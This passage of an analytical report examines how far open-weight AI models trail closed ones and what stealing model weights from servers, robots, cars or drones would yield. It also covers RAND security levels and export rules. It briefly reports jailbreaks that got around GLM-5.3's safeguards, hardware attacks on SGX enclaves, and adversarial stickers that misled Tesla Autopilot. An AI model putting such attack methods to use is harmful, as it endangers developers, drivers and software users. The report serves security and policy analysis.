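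In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

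The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November, and it then grew daily because no better open model appeared. Raschka found that the gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so a lag of two to six months has been normal since 2024.

Other measurements cover different abilities and use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests with results on eight private ones, whose questions are not online. Two estimates cover cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

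| Source | Abilities measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | About 3 months (best American model, about 6) |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

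The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shortest estimates may be too short. A model's score can rise without the model becoming more useful if developers tune it to well-known tests or the questions end up in its training data. If this raises the scores of open models more than those of closed ones, the true gap is wider than public tests indicate.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the cybersecurity scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

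AISI had found the gap narrowing, from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months for newer open models. Epoch AI's later estimate is slightly longer, but the two organisations used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

### What a thief would gain

These gaps hardly matter for a copied phone model, because the model was never near the frontier and better ones were free to download before the phone went on sale.

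A thief who copies a frontier model gains a head start of, at most, roughly the time open models need to match it, minus the time spent on extraction. If open models take five months to match a new closed model, a thief who copies it in two months gets a head start of three months. A thief who needs six months gets no new general ability, although a competitor might still learn something from the weights. A defence that only delays extraction can therefore prevent much of the harm.

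A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If attackers had stolen a copy in April, the defenders would have lost that head start.

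Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to anyone who wanted them. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the dangers of an open one, but Epoch AI's work supports their claim. Its researchers reported in October that they had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

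A thief who copied Mythos Preview in December would therefore gain much less than one who copied it in April, but might still gain something. In October, Mythos Preview's score of 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was still higher than GLM-5.3's 160.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that governments could no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions. That is probably true of the level of ability that Mythos Preview introduced, but closed weights are still worth protecting because the best closed models have kept advancing. Each new one starts a period in which a stolen copy would offer abilities that no downloadable model has.

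Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the full gap between open models and the laboratories is longer, but this matters little for devices because a model is no longer secret once a company ships it to customers.

### Frontier models on customers' premises

Until recently, stealing a frontier model meant breaking into the systems of its developer or a cloud company. Google now installs some Gemini models on site at organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere. When Google announced the plan in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model available this way. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models for customers' own hardware.

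According to Google Cloud, a customer of the connected version buys a server of an exact type that Google has certified, with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and gives Google its identification numbers. A Google technician visits to install the software. The model runs in enclaves that protect whole virtual machines, and the server regularly sends Google an attestation. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact returns. Google Cloud says these measures protect both the model's weights and customers' data.

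This protection is much stronger than anything known to protect a language model on a phone. A customer cannot simply disconnect the server from the internet and work on it undisturbed while the model runs. Registering each machine may also help stop a thief who tries to obtain the weights for an unapproved computer.

The server that runs Gemini in customers' buildings has removable DDR5 memory modules and relies on Intel's SGX for attestation. TEE.fail extracted SGX attestation keys from a server with that kind of memory, and Intel does not promise that SGX will withstand physical attacks of that type. Google's protection therefore depends partly on customers not tampering with the hardware. Nobody has publicly reported extracting Gemini from such a server, so the risk is an inference from attacks on similar equipment.

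In June 2026, Google's documentation for the connected version listed only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, so a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash would add little to what people can already download. Putting Google's newest model on the same server would create a much larger risk, even with no change to the hardware.

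For customers who want no connection to Google, Google Cloud offers an air-gapped version of its on-premises platform, cut off from outside networks. Cirrascale, a company that hosts AI hardware, advertises Gemini in that form. An air-gapped server cannot check in with Google every half hour, so it lacks that safeguard.

Google has also announced plans to put Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners run for customers in Europe and elsewhere. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a partner can run the system for up to 12 months without any connection to Google and can block updates. Google had given no launch date by November.

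A partner running a data centre has more to lose from theft than an anonymous phone owner, and can guard the hardware better than most customers. Twelve months is longer than every gap in the table above. If a system stayed disconnected and kept the same model for that long, free models would probably overtake it before the twelve months were up, so the weights would be most worth stealing in the first few months after installation.

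### Robots and cars

Robot models turn camera images and instructions into movements. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that runs on the robot without a network connection, and at first offered it only to selected testers. Google said that developers could adapt the model to a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Anyone who extracted the weights might be able to do the same.

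Free alternatives to private robot models exist too. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0, a predecessor of its π0.7 model, in February 2025. NVIDIA released GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, a month later. But the measurements by Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI cover language models, so they do not show how far the best private robot models are ahead of the free ones. The gap could be wider than for language models, because recordings of robots at work are much scarcer than text.

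A thief also needs a suitable robot. A language model runs on any computer with enough memory, but a robot model is built for particular cameras, joints and motors, and may need retraining to work on a different robot. The weights are therefore more useful to a competing robot maker than to someone with no robotics experience, so a theft could cause the developer a large loss while posing little danger to the public.

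Much the same applies to driving systems. Anyone can already get basic automated steering, because the US company comma.ai publishes the model behind openpilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla's weights could still save a rival from collecting a huge amount of driving data, though the Berlin researchers did not report decrypting the weights.

With cars, the more serious danger is that someone will use the weights to find the model's mistakes. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab studied the networks inside a Tesla Autopilot computer it had gained control of. The researchers then made images that switched on the car's wipers in dry conditions, and they got the car to steer towards the wrong lane by placing small stickers on the road. Tesla replied that a driver could override the steering at any time.

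Downloading openpilot would not have shown how a Tesla would react, and every car running the same version of Tesla's model probably shares that model's weaknesses.

### Captured drones

Military drones are the devices most likely to end up in an opponent's hands. Radio jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, so a drone that recognises targets or landmarks by itself has to carry its model on board. Any such drone that crashes without being destroyed could give the opponent a copy of the model.

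In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, contained an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module and could search for and select targets using AI. Other Ukrainian officials reported finding Jetson hardware in a newer version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. These announcements do not describe anyone copying a model from the captured hardware, but intelligence agencies would have good reasons to keep quiet if they had done so.

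Whether someone can copy the model from a drone depends on how the manufacturer set up its computer. Little would prevent copying if the computer were as open as the NVIDIA board Naskar tested, but it could be considerably harder if the manufacturer had encrypted the model and blocked access to the running system. A crash or explosion might also destroy the storage.

A captured target-recognition model is probably too narrow to give an army a new kind of weapon, and networks that find vehicles in pictures have been free to download for years. The training data is scarce, especially aerial pictures of real military equipment in different seasons and under camouflage. The weights contain some of the information from those pictures, so an opponent could use them to improve its own system. It could also test which kinds of camouflage hide a tank from the model and use those until the developer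 retrains the model.

Both sides would need to act quickly, because drone makers change their designs often in wartime and a weakness found in one version may disappear in the next. Manufacturers can also plan for lost drones from the start by giving each type only the model it needs, so that a crash doesn't expose a more general system.

### How security guidance treats weights

Most official thinking about weight theft assumes that the weights are in a developer's data centre. The best-known framework is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research organisation RAND published in May 2024. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop.

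| Security level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In its report, RAND judged the highest security level unattainable at the time and thought reaching it would take years of work and government help. RAND also recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and letting fewer people access them. It later condensed its advice into a shorter playbook. Google has since used RAND's levels in its safety framework to describe how well it should protect its most capable models.

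Shipping a model on devices goes against RAND's recommendations, because each device holds another copy outside the developer's control. Google's unencrypted SafetyCore filter would not have met even the first of RAND's security levels, but RAND designed those levels for frontier models, and a small image filter does not need protection from foreign intelligence services. An on-premises Gemini server is closer to the kind of system the levels were designed for. A developer aiming for level 3 on such a server has to treat the customer's staff as insiders, although it did not hire them and cannot supervise them.

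### How export rules treat weights

Governments can also use trade law to control where weights go. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced the country's first export control on model weights, as part of a wider rule on AI chips. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to most countries. The control exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

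A phone model would have been far below the limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with 4 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 4 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²³ calculations, about 1/400 of the limit. Shipping a server abroad would probably have required a licence if it contained the weights of a large enough closed model.

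The rule never took full effect. The department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, and said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

China proposed its own controls in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of some models overseas. Foreign customers could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because these provide answers without handing over the weights. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, as the American rule did, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes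 effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The distinction between deploying a model and giving access to it works well for servers. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model in a foreign customer's building would be deploying it overseas, while one that ran the model in Shanghai and answered the same customer's questions from there would only be giving access. The distinction applies less clearly to a car or robot that leaves China with a model already inside, because the buyer receives a finished product but may also be able to extract the weights.
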